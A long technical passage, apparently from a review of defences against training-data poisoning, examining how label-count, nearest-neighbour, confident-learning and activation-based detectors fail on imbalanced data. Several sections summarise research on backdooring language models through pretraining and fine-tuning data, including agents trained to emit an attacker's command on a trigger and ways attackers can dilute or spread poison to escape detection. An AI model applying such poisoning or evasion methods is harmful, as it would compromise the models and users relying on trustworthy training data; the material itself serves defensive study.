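| Label-consistent | No | 87% | 34% | 41% | 5% |
| Sinusoidal signal | No | 91% | 41% | 96% | 90% |
| Input-aware | Yes | 93% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| WaNet | Yes | 95% | 97% | 93% | 93% |

The two clean-label attacks mostly performed poorly when the target class was rare, because they can alter only images already in that class. The exception was the sinusoidal attack, which overlays a wave pattern and still succeeded 90% of the time on the 100-class set. The attacks that change labels worked about equally well on rare and common targets. Pang and colleagues suggest that relabelled images come to dominate a rare class, which makes the link between trigger and label easier to learn.

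A class made up mostly of relabelled images is easy to notice when compared with a baseline, so an attacker targeting a rare class may have to accept a weaker attack to avoid changing the counts.

### Text without class labels

Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from a huge collection of documents called pretraining data. These documents have no class labels, so a label-frequency check has nothing to count.

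An attacker can poison this text with very few documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

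A defender could try to replace the missing labels by sorting documents into subjects and counting the documents in each. Suppose the average document has 1,000 tokens and all 250 poisoned ones fall into a subject that normally makes up 0.1% of the collection. They would shift that subject's count by 2.3 standard errors in the smallest model's data (about 12 million documents), but by only 0.5 in the largest model's data (about 260 million). An attacker could make the shift even smaller by spreading the poisoned documents over many subjects.

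Anthropic cautions that the study tested only a simple, low-stakes backdoor, and that the number of documents may not be an attacker's main difficulty. Getting any chosen text into the training data is harder, and an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) identify one possible route, posting on public discussion pages that web crawlers collect. They also developed a method for estimating how much of this text remains after developers filter the data.

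More harmful behaviour seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data as agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string.

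The figure was 1.4% in a single run with the rare string and a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, compared with 20% in a similar run at 0.1%. The lower rate still meant 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, so the finding that 250 documents are enough doesn't apply to every kind of backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also gives a reason for caution about a fixed number, because sensitivity to poisoning in its experiments depended on model size and on how far training had progressed.

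Filtering is difficult even at 0.1%, because the most effective poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments read like ordinary text. The researchers consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before it runs them than to filter.

Lowering the poisoning rate can make an attack stronger. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on examples of cheating to pass a grading script, each with a prompt saying that passing was the only goal. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned responses at about 7%, similar to that of the original model. When the examples made up only 20% of the training data and the rest were clean examples with a normal prompt, the rate under the special prompt rose to 16%.

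Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples teach the model to associate the bad behaviour with the special prompt rather than with the whole task. They found a similar effect in a digit classifier with mislabelled data. Adding clean examples can therefore make the backdoor stronger while also making it harder to detect by counting labels, because the label shares move closer to the baseline.

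### Preference data

Language-model developers also use preference data, in which a person chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt. Each choice is labeled "first" or "second". Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments that planted backdoors by poisoning preference data. If developers show the two answers in random order, each label should appear about half the time in a clean dataset.

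Suppose the first answer wins in a share p of clean comparisons, and an attacker reverses a fraction f of the choices without regard to the order of the answers. The new share is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + f(1 − 2p).

When p is one half, the second term is zero, so the share stays at one half for any f. The attacker could reverse every choice in the dataset without changing the label counts.

If people slightly favour whichever answer comes first, the counts contain only a little information about an attack. If p is 52% and an attacker reverses 5% of the choices, the share of choices for the first answer falls to 51.8%. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, that shift is 0.4 standard errors, so TPR can exceed FPR by at most about 16 percentage points. Some datasets don't record the order and store each comparison as one "chosen" answer and one "rejected" answer, so the two labels are always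 equal in number, whatever the attacker does.

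## Can comparing each label with similar examples do better?

Checking whether each label matches those of similar examples can catch many attacks that leave the label counts unchanged, but it also tends to flag clean examples from rare classes. For instance, if an attacker swaps 20 labels each way in the spam-filter company's data, the label counts stay the same. But the 20 spam emails now labelled "legitimate" still resemble the other 80 spam emails, so their labels look out of place.

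These methods examine one example at a time, so a defender can remove or relabel the suspects without throwing out a whole class.

### Voting among nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a simple vote. For each training example, the defender does the following:

1. Find the k other examples nearest to it, by the straight-line distance between their features (such as word counts or pixel values).
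2. Find the most common label among those neighbours, and the share of them that have it.
3. If that share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise, leave its label alone.

With k = 10 and η = 0.8, an email labelled "legitimate" becomes "spam" if at least eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled spam. The defender can repeat the process until no more labels change. The method works best against labels flipped far from the boundary between the two classes, which are the easiest to spot and also tend to do the most damage.

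Paudice and colleagues tested the vote on breast-tumour measurements, handwritten 1s and 7s, and emails, with only 100 training examples each. Their attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and flipped labels one at a time, choosing the most harmful flip at each step. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classifier's error by 2.8 on the tumours, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the emails. With the vote, the error stayed close to its original level on the tumours and emails and rose only slightly on the digits. Without an attack, the vote made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it relabelled some clean examples.

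These results are for η = 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so every example takes the majority label of its neighbours. A higher η changed fewer labels and stopped less of the attack. The defender chose k using 100 trusted examples, as many as the training set contained.

Paudice and colleagues expected the vote to relabel a similar fraction of clean examples in each class, so its mistakes wouldn't favour either class. That is plausible for their data, where the larger class was never more than 1.7 times the size of the smaller, but not for a long-tailed dataset.

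### Voting in a network's feature space

Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) instead compared activations, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute for an input. They used the layer just before the output, where images of the same class tend to have similar activations. Distances between these activations are called distances in the network's feature space.

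The defence is meant for clean-label attacks. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one photograph of an airplane as a frog. The attacker slightly alters some frog photographs until their activations are close to the airplane's. The photographs still look like frogs, so their labels seem correct, but in feature space they are close to airplanes. A model trained on them extends its "frog" region to include the attacker's airplane.

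Deep k-NN finds each training image's k nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. The altered frogs are removed because their neighbours are mostly airplanes. For this to work reliably, k should be more than twice the number of poisoned images. Otherwise, an altered frog may have enough other altered frogs among its neighbours to make "frog" the most common label.

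Peri and colleagues tested this comparison on CIFAR-10 against two attacks. Feature collision moves every poisoned image close to the target photograph in feature space, while the convex polytope attack surrounds the target with poisoned images.

| Attack | Poisoned images per attack | k | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
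| Convex polytope | 5 | 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |

None of the attacks succeeded after filtering. In the convex polytope test, each training set had only about 500 images, so the defence removed about 21 clean images along with the five poisoned ones. Its precision was therefore about 19%.

In both tests, the network had already learned its features from clean images, which a defender may not have. Peri and colleagues also warn that the defence may work less well if the poisoned images don't cluster near the target, and an attacker who knows about the filter could try to prevent that clustering.

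### Why rare classes lose the vote

An example in a class of ten has at most nine neighbours with its own label. If k = 25, at least sixteen of its neighbours must come from other classes, however tightly the class clusters. If all sixteen share one label, that label has a 16 to 9 majority, so deep k-NN removes the clean example and nearest-neighbour relabelling with η = 0.5 gives it the wrong label.

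Deep k-NN removes the example if ten or more of the sixteen votes share a label, but keeps it if they split eight and eight between two classes. Relabelling with η = 0.5 needs at least thirteen of the 25 votes to agree. Raising η to 0.7 would protect this example, since even all sixteen votes are only 64% of the total, but would also leave more of the attacker's labels unchanged.

A smaller k helps up to a point. At k = 17, the nine neighbours from the rare class could outvote the other eight. But k should be more than twice the number of poisoned examples, so k = 17 allows for at most eight. For a species with only two photographs in iNaturalist, k would have to be 1 to guarantee that the species' label wins the vote.

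This check can fail badly on an imbalanced dataset such as HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images. Its largest class has 6,705 images of ordinary moles, while the other six classes have 3,310 images in total. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. With k = 6,705, more than half of any image's neighbours must be moles, because there are too few other images. The vote would remove all 3,310 images in the other classes, including every melanoma, regardless of how they looked.

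Peri and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance on a dataset with 50 images in each of ten classes, using k = 100. This time the attacker's target was a photograph of a frog, and the five poisoned images were ships. They reduced the number of frog images and kept every other class at 50. The defence became less reliable with fewer than 35 frogs (70% of the full class size), because too few remained to outvote the ships.

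Clean frogs could also be wrongly flagged. With 35 frogs in the set, each has at most 34 frog neighbours, and its other 66 or more could include all 50 ships. Peri and colleagues combined the two kinds of error using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for random guessing. It was lowest when frogs were modestly under-represented, where the vote could be wrong about both frogs and poisoned ships. They don't report the false positive rate separately, so it may have peaked at a different level of imbalance.

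Copying the frog images until the class was back to full size made the defence succeed almost every time, however few distinct images there were. It also improved accuracy on new images by about 8% when the class was very small, but improved the correlation only a little.

The experiment copied only clean images, because the poisoned ones belonged to a full-size class. If the attacker had given them the rare label, the defender would have copied them too, and every copy would have supported that label. Copying can also make the vote meaningless if k is small. If a defender copies a class of ten images equally until it has 500, each image has 49 other copies. With k = 25, all its nearest neighbours are copies of itself, so it always passes.

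*An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) instead sets k to the square root of the size of the class the example is labelled as. An example labelled as a class of 5,000 is compared with about 71 neighbours, and one labelled as a class of ten with about three. This gives clean examples of rare classes a fair chance of passing the check, but three similar poisoned examples could also pass, because each would share its label with two of its three neighbours.

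*TailedCore* (2025) found the same conflict, which it calls the "tail-versus-noise" trade-off, in systems that look for defects in images. One existing method filtered out defects but discarded rare classes with them, while another kept both.

### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each label with a classifier's predictions, so it draws on similar examples only indirectly, through what the classifier has learned. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method with four steps:

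1. Split the data into parts. Train a classifier on all but one part, use it to predict the probability of each class for the part left out, and repeat for every part. No classifier then judges an example it trained on.
2. For each class j, average the predicted probability of j over the n_j examples labelled j. This average is the threshold: t_j = (1/n_j) · Σ p_j(x).
3. For each example, find every class whose predicted probability reaches that class's threshold. The most probable of these is the suspected true label. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out.
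4. Count the examples in a table with a row for each given label and a column for each suspected true label. Examples off the diagonal, where the two disagree, are the suspects.

The per-class thresholds matter because classifiers are often less confident about rare classes. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) illustrates this with a toy dataset where one class has 10% of the examples. A detector using the raw probabilities treated every example in that class as suspect. After calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match how often the classifier is right, the detector flagged examples from both classes.

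Suppose a skin-lesion classifier gives moles an average probability of 0.95 on images labelled as moles, but gives dermatofibroma only 0.40 on images labelled as dermatofibroma. Confident learning uses these averages as its thresholds. The next table compares it with the simpler rule of flagging any label that isn't the class the classifier rates most probable.

| Given label | Probability of mole | Probability of dermatofibroma | Top-choice rule | Confident learning |
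|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma | 0.55 | 0.45 | Flags | Passes |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.97 | 0.03 | Flags | Flags |
| Mole | 0.56 | 0.44 | Passes | Flags |

The first image passes because 0.45 is a typical score for a dermatofibroma, while 0.55 is very low for a mole. The third could be a dermatofibroma that someone relabelled as a mole, which the top-choice rule would miss. It could also be an odd-looking mole, in which case the lower threshold has caused a false alarm.

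Northcutt and colleagues found 86% of the errors in a version of CIFAR-10 with 20% of its labels wrong. Their precision was 67%, which works out to a false positive rate of about 11%. But CIFAR-10 is balanced, so they also tried Amazon reviews, of which 79% had five stars, 12% had three and 9% had one. The method removed about 246,000 of a million training reviews, and accuracy after 50 passes through the data rose from 84.4% to 90.1%.

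The thresholds may have contributed little to that result, because the top-choice rule reached 90.0%. The difference was larger after five passes, at 86.4% against 85.2%. Overall accuracy also doesn't show accuracy on the one-star reviews, since a classifier could get about 79% on a similar mix by always answering "five stars".

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. Attackers can break this assumption by choosing which examples to relabel. A backdoor attacker who stamps a trigger on every relabelled image also gives the classifier a consistent pattern to learn, so it may assign high probabilities to the false labels of held-out images.

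Honest errors can have the same effect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited 400,000 labelled documents and found frequent, systematic errors, because nobody had clearly defined the boundaries between categories. A model trained on the labels learned the wrong convention and applied it with high confidence, so measuring the error rate required human review.

### What can human review settle?

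All these methods flag labels that don't fit, and most such labels have innocent explanations. Annotators make mistakes, and some examples are hard to classify or belong to more than one class. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Northcutt and colleagues reported 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method classified as missiles. An attacker who relabelled missiles as projectiles would produce the same pattern, but here the two categories overlap. ImageNet also has two classes for the same type of swimsuit.

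Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, later asked people to check the labels that confident learning had flagged in ten well-known datasets. Five workers examined each example, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average across the datasets, 51% of the flags were correct, but the figure varied greatly.

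| Dataset | Flagged and checked | Confirmed as wrong | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

A confirmed error doesn't always have an obvious correction. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, a majority of workers agreed on the suggested replacement label for 1,428. They decided that both the original and suggested labels applied to 597 images and that neither applied to 293, and they reached no agreement on the other 598. The false alarms included unusual but correct examples, such as a view from inside an airplane cockpit labelled as an airplane.

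A human reviewer can often tell whether a label is wrong, but would need other evidence, such as many similar errors from one contributor, to tell whether someone made it wrong on purpose. Review can also undo the correct detection of a clean-label attack. Someone checking the altered frog images that Deep k-NN had correctly flagged would see ordinary frogs with the right label, and might put them back in the dataset.

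### Newer detectors

Recent methods find more wrong labels, but they are less likely to catch a label changed to a similar class. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an audit that flagged at most 1.0% of the examples in clean datasets. Its average precision was at least 93% on three image collections with wrong labels. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 97% of labels changed to a random species, but only 49% of those changed to a related one. An attacker could therefore avoid detection more easily by relabelling examples as a similar class. Like other checks, label-error detectors lose precision when errors are rare, as *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) points out.

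Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that no detector was best in every setting. The most consistent one averaged the classifier's probabilities over all of training, then compared the given label's average with the highest average among the other labels. But their test let each method flag exactly as many examples as there were errors, a number that a defender rarely knows. They also reduced their credit-card fraud data to two legitimate transactions for each fraudulent one, which removed most of its natural imbalance.

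Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MISF*, tested detectors on satellite images in 45 classes. With 20% of labels changed at random, a vote among ten neighbours found 99% of the errors but also flagged 28% of clean images. Their own method, which trains on a few trusted images and many computer-generated ones, also found 99% but flagged only 7% of clean images. Against four backdoor attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, it found almost all the poisoned images and flagged about 4% of the clean ones, so only about 21% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Confident learning did no better than guessing in their label tests, which is so far from earlier results that I suspect a problem with the set-up.

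Correcting more labels doesn't necessarily make a better model when the data are imbalanced. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CARE*, using 100 classes of photographs with an imbalance ratio of 10 and wrong labels on half the images. They compared their own correction method, which requires stronger agreement before accepting a label for a rare class, with two settings of a method that treats all classes alike.

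| Labels used for training | Wrong labels | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 50% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Same rule for all classes, first setting | 24% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Same rule for all classes, second setting | 25% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Stricter rule for rare classes | 28% | 80.9% | 80.2% |

Of the three corrections, the stricter rule left the most wrong labels but gave the best accuracy, because it corrected the rare classes better. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) likewise reports that ordinary correction methods struggle with rare classes and can add new errors to them.

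### Limiting the share of false alarms

A defender can also control the false-discovery rate for individual examples instead of whole classes. *Delving into Noisy Label Detection with Clean Data* (Yu, Ma and Liu, 2023) does this with a small trusted set and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Such methods generally give each example a p-value by comparing how well it fits its label with how well the trusted examples fit theirs. With 1,000 trusted examples, an example that fits its label worse than all of them gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/1,001.

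The lowest possible p-value, 1/1,001, may not be low enough to find a small attack. Suppose a defender checks 50,000 examples and accepts a false-discovery rate of 10%. The limit for the r-th lowest p-value is r × 0.1/50,000, which reaches 1/1,001 only when r is 500. If 100 poisoned examples get the lowest possible p-value, about 50 clean ones will get it by chance. Only about 150 examples then have that p-value, so the procedure flags nothing. With about 5,000 trusted examples, it could flag the 100 poisoned examples.

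The limit applies to all classes together, so it may not protect a rare one. If a detector flagged 1,000 images in HAM10000 and 100 were clean, it would meet a 10% target even if all 100 were dermatofibromas, which would be 87% of that class. Calculating p-values separately for each class would be fairer, but with 20 trusted dermatofibromas the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, which is too high to be useful here. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) also explains that the rate is only an average, so the share of false alarms in any one dataset can be higher.

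*Knockoffs-SPR* (2023) takes the opposite approach and limits the share of wrong labels among the examples it keeps. This can help when many labels are wrong, but it offers little protection against a small attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a defender could keep the entire dataset and still meet a 5% limit.

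## Can a trained model's activations reveal poisoned examples?

Activations can often separate poisoned examples from clean ones with the same label. But most methods use group sizes or comparisons between classes to decide which group is poisoned, and class imbalance can distort both.

In a class targeted by a backdoor, clean and poisoned examples get the same label for different reasons. For example, the model that learned to read a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign recognises real speed-limit signs by their usual features, but it labels poisoned examples "speed limit" because of the sticker and perhaps some features of a stop sign. The activations leading up to the label may therefore differ, and those for the "speed limit" class may form two groups.

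Clean and poisoned images can be hard to tell apart by their pixels alone. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, then tried to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. They sorted 58.6% of the images correctly using raw pixels and 99.97% using the model's activations.

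### Activation clustering

Their method, activation clustering, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the activations of its last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Within each class, reduce each example's activations to about ten numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for combinations of activations that vary independently of one another.
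4. Split each class in two with k-means, which reassigns examples until each one is closer to the average of its own group than to the average of the other.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two groups even when a class is clean. The test that takes the least computation compares the sizes of the two groups. In the clean classes that Chen and colleagues examined, the split was often close to even and never more lopsided than 70 to 30. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class can therefore suspect any group smaller than that.

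Another test, the silhouette score, measures how distinct the two groups are. For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the class's score is the average over its examples. A score near 1 means two well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the split is fairly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues compared clean and poisoned versions of ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The clean versions scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and the poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. The ranges overlap, so no limit would have sorted all of them correctly. For warning signs, the clean and poisoned versions both scored 0.09. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, also object that the right limit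 depends on the kind of data.

The most reliable test in the original experiments also took the most computation. The defender trains a new model without the suspect group, then uses it to classify that group. The new model should mostly give clean examples their existing label and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from. The defender divides the number of examples that get their existing label by the number that get the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poisoning. In the experiments, the ratios were at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

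A person can also inspect the groups. When Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in film reviews, the method split the reviews labelled "negative" into groups of 4,798 and 479. The most prominent words in the smaller group included "good", "fun" and the trigger, a made-up signature. A reviewer could easily infer from that list that someone had added the signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

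### When the smaller group is the clean one

The size test is a frequency check applied within a class, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose an attacker adds 100 poisoned images to one class of the long-tailed ten-class dataset, and k-means separates them perfectly from the clean images. If the defender suspects any group that makes up less than 25% of its class, the test flags the poisoned images only if the attacker chose a class with more than 300 clean images.

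| Clean images in the class | Poisoned share of the class | Does the test flag a group? | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | Yes, the poisoned one | Poisoned |
| 645 | 13% | Yes, the poisoned one | Poisoned |
| 232 | 30% | No | Poisoned |
| 83 | 55% | No | Clean |
| 50 | 67% | No | Clean |

In the class of 50, a defender who removed the smaller group would delete all the clean images and keep all the poisoned ones. If the class had only 20 clean images, they would make up 17% of it, and the test would flag them as poisoned.

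A silhouette score measures how distinct the groups are, but it doesn't identify which one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues treat the smaller group as poisoned because they assume that an attacker can't poison more than half of a class. That is reasonable for a class of 5,000 images, where an attacker would have to add more than 5,000 to break the assumption, but in a class of 50, an attacker would only have to add 51.

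Retraining could also fail here if the defender left out the 50 clean images, because the new model would learn that class only from the 100 poisoned ones. It would probably assign many of the clean images to other classes, which would make them look poisoned. The defender might then correctly flag the poisoned group too, leaving the class with no images.

Large classes have a different problem, because k-means may not isolate a group that makes up only 2% of the class. Suppose the clean examples vary along one direction in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, while the poisoned examples lie a distance Δ away in another direction. The aim of k-means is to make the average squared distance from each example to its group's centre as small as possible. Cutting the bell curve in half lowers that average by about 0.64σ². If the poisoned examples make up a share s of the class, separating them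 lowers it by

s(1 − s)Δ².

So k-means favours the useful split only if this is more than 0.64σ². Δ has to be at least 1.7σ when a third of the class is poisoned, 2.7σ at 10%, and 5.7σ at 2%. These figures leave out the step that reduces the activations to ten numbers. Including it would change them, but a smaller poisoned share would still be harder to isolate.

Chen and colleagues tested classes that were roughly 10% to 33% poisoned, where the split is easier to find. Xiang and colleagues point out that k-means often can't clearly separate poisoned images from clean ones.

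### Natural subgroups

A clean class can also contain two distinct groups. Suppose a "truck" class has 950 photographs of delivery lorries and 50 of fire engines. The fire engines may form a small, separate group in the activations, which is the pattern the size and silhouette tests are meant to detect. Retraining might not show that they are clean either, since a model trained without the fire engine photographs might assign them to another class.

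Chen and colleagues tested a version of this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still separated clean from poisoned images with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that the model didn't learn to represent 7s, 8s and 9s very differently because it wasn't trained to distinguish them from each other, only from other digits such as 4. But the clean merged class split 70 to 30, as unevenly as any clean class in the study, and tied for the highest silhouette score among clean classes.

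The three digits were about equally common, so this experiment provides little evidence about a class with one large subgroup and one small one. If the model's activations separate a rare subgroup, the size test can wrongly flag it as poison even when all the dataset's classes are the same size.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports less favourable results for silhouette scores. It looked for patterns that act like triggers in models that nobody had attacked, then mixed images carrying those patterns with clean ones. The scores of the clean and mixed sets overlapped, and many of the highest belonged to clean sets, so a high score can occur without any poison. This is a harder test than ordinary poisoning, because the models hadn't trained on the triggers and so were less likely to represent them separately.

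A defence can allow for natural subgroups by letting a class have more than two groups. Xiang and colleagues describe an earlier defence, cluster impurity, that estimates the number of groups from the data and then blurs the images in each one. Blurring should destroy a faint trigger, so the model's prediction should change for many poisoned images but fewer clean ones. A group of fire engine images could then pass, because blurring wouldn't change their predicted class. But the estimated number of groups depends heavily on how many activations the method uses. Xiang and colleagues found that with too many activations, the method always estimated one group, even in the poisoned class.

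### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, avoided splitting the class in two and instead gave every example an outlier score. For each class, their method does the following:

1. Record the activations R(x) of every example x in the class, and subtract the class average R̄.
2. Find the direction v in which the results vary most. In mathematical terms, this is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred activations.
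3. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction: τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If the defender believes there are at most m poisoned examples, the method removes 1.5m from every class.

The defender then trains a new model on what remains.

This works because mixing two groups adds variation along the line between their centres. If the poisoned share is s and the centres are Δ apart, the mixture adds s(1 − s)Δ² to the variance in that direction. When this is large enough, v points roughly from the clean group towards the poisoned one. Tran and colleagues prove that a cut-off can separate the groups well if s is below one half and

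Δ² ≥ 6σ²/s,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Fewer than a share s of the clean examples then score above the cut-off, and fewer than a share s of the poisoned ones score below it. For a class that is 10% poisoned, the centres must be at least 7.7σ apart. At 2%, they must be 17σ apart. The method may work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

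Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 photographs in each class, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class. The method usually removed all or nearly all of them, but it missed 57 in one run. After retraining, the backdoor worked about as rarely as on a model trained on clean data. When they merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and poisoned it with cars, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. As with the merged digits, the two natural subgroups were the same size.

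The method always removes some images, and Xiang and colleagues note that it doesn't test whether an attack has happened or which class the attacker chose. With m = 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, so at least 93% of the removed images are clean. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where each class still had more than 4,600 images and the retrained models' accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93%.

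The method would do much more damage to a long-tailed dataset. If a defender believes there are at most 100 poisoned images and applies the method to the clean ten-class dataset, it removes 150 images from each class, or the whole class if it has fewer than 150.

| Clean images in the class | Removed | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| 1,077 | 150 | 14% |
| 387 | 150 | 39% |
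| 232 | 150 | 65% |
| 139 | 139 | 100% |
| 83 | 83 | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% |

The three smallest classes disappear, although nobody has attacked the dataset.

Removing the same percentage from each class would protect small classes but could miss poisoned images. If the attacker added 100 images to the class of 50, two thirds of the class would be poisoned. The clean images would be twice as far from the class average as the poisoned ones, so their scores would be about four times as high. If the defender removed 3% of each class, the four or five images removed from this one would probably all be clean.

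Realistic attacks can also poison only a small share of the training data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code that worked every time with a poisoning rate of only 1%.

### SCAn

Activation clustering and spectral signatures analyse each class separately. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, argued that a defender can learn more by comparing classes, particularly when an attacker has designed the poison to blend in with the clean examples. Their method is the statistical contamination analyser (SCAn).

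SCAn treats an example's activations as the sum of two parts:

activations = class identity + variation.

In face recognition, each person is a class. The identity part represents who the person is, and the variation part represents features such as pose, expression and lighting. SCAn assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every clean class, since anyone can smile or turn their head. This lets a defender estimate the distribution from a small set of trusted examples and apply it to every class.

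For each class, SCAn compares two explanations. In the first, all the examples vary around one centre. In the second, they form two groups with different centres but the same kind of variation. To find the groups, SCAn starts with a random split, calculates the two centres, moves each example to the group that fits it better, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then calculates a likelihood-ratio statistic, which works out as

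J = Σ [d(x, one centre)² − d(x, centre of its group)²].

The sum covers every example x in the class. The distance d is measured relative to normal variation, so an unusual difference counts for more than a common one. A large J means two groups fit the class much better than one.

Finally, SCAn converts each class's J value into a robust z-score, as a label-frequency check can do with class sizes. SCAn flags any class that scores above about 7.4.

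Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on 1,376 backdoored models that classify 43 kinds of traffic sign. With the threshold set to catch 99.5% of the poisoned classes, it flagged no clean classes. Activation clustering did equally well on these ordinary backdoors, so SCAn was better only against attacks designed to blend the two groups. SCAn also needed few trusted examples. In one experiment, 0.3% of the dataset was enough.

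Natural subgroups raised SCAn's scores in one test on a large collection of faces, where people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes. The difference between a person's baby and adult faces doesn't appear in most people's photographs, so it breaks the assumption of shared variation. These scores were still well below those of the poisoned classes.

Class size may matter as well, because J is a sum over examples. Even a clean class with a single bell-shaped group gets a positive J, since splitting the group in half brings the examples closer to a centre. The gain is about 0.64 per example, so J would be about 3,200 for a clean class of 5,000 and 32 for one of 50. If J were proportional to class size, the ordinary moles in the clean skin-lesion collection HAM10000 would have a robust z-score of about 10.5, and SCAn would flag them.

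That calculation probably overstates the problem. With hundreds of activations per example, small classes contain many chance patterns, which raise their J values closer to those of large classes. SCAn also raised no false alarms under ordinary attacks on the traffic-sign dataset, which has some class imbalance, though much less than many long-tailed datasets.

The trusted examples could be another weak point. If a defender chose 1,000 images at random from HAM10000, about 670 would be ordinary moles and 11 would be dermatofibromas. SCAn would learn normal variation mostly from the moles. If dermatofibromas vary differently, a clean dermatofibroma class could look like two groups.

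### MM-BD

Someone who downloads a finished model may have no training examples to sort into groups. The detector in *MM-BD*, which looks for a class with an unusually large maximum margin, needs only the model itself. A model gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. For an input x, the margin of class c is

margin = g_c(x) − (highest logit of any other class),

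where g_c(x) is the logit of class c. The detector starts from images of random noise and changes their pixels step by step to make this margin as large as possible. It does this from 30 random starting points for each class and keeps the largest margin it finds.

A backdoor enlarges the target class's margin because its trigger is usually the same in every poisoned image, so the model learns to respond to it very strongly. Pictures of birds, by contrast, differ in species, pose and background.

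The paper illustrates this with a simple linear model. Suppose the model classifies every training example with a margin of at least τ. A clean stop sign then scores at least τ higher as a stop sign than as a speed-limit sign. After the attacker adds the trigger and changes the label, the same image must score at least τ higher as a speed-limit sign. The trigger must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ, with at least τ to cancel the original margin and another τ to create the new one.

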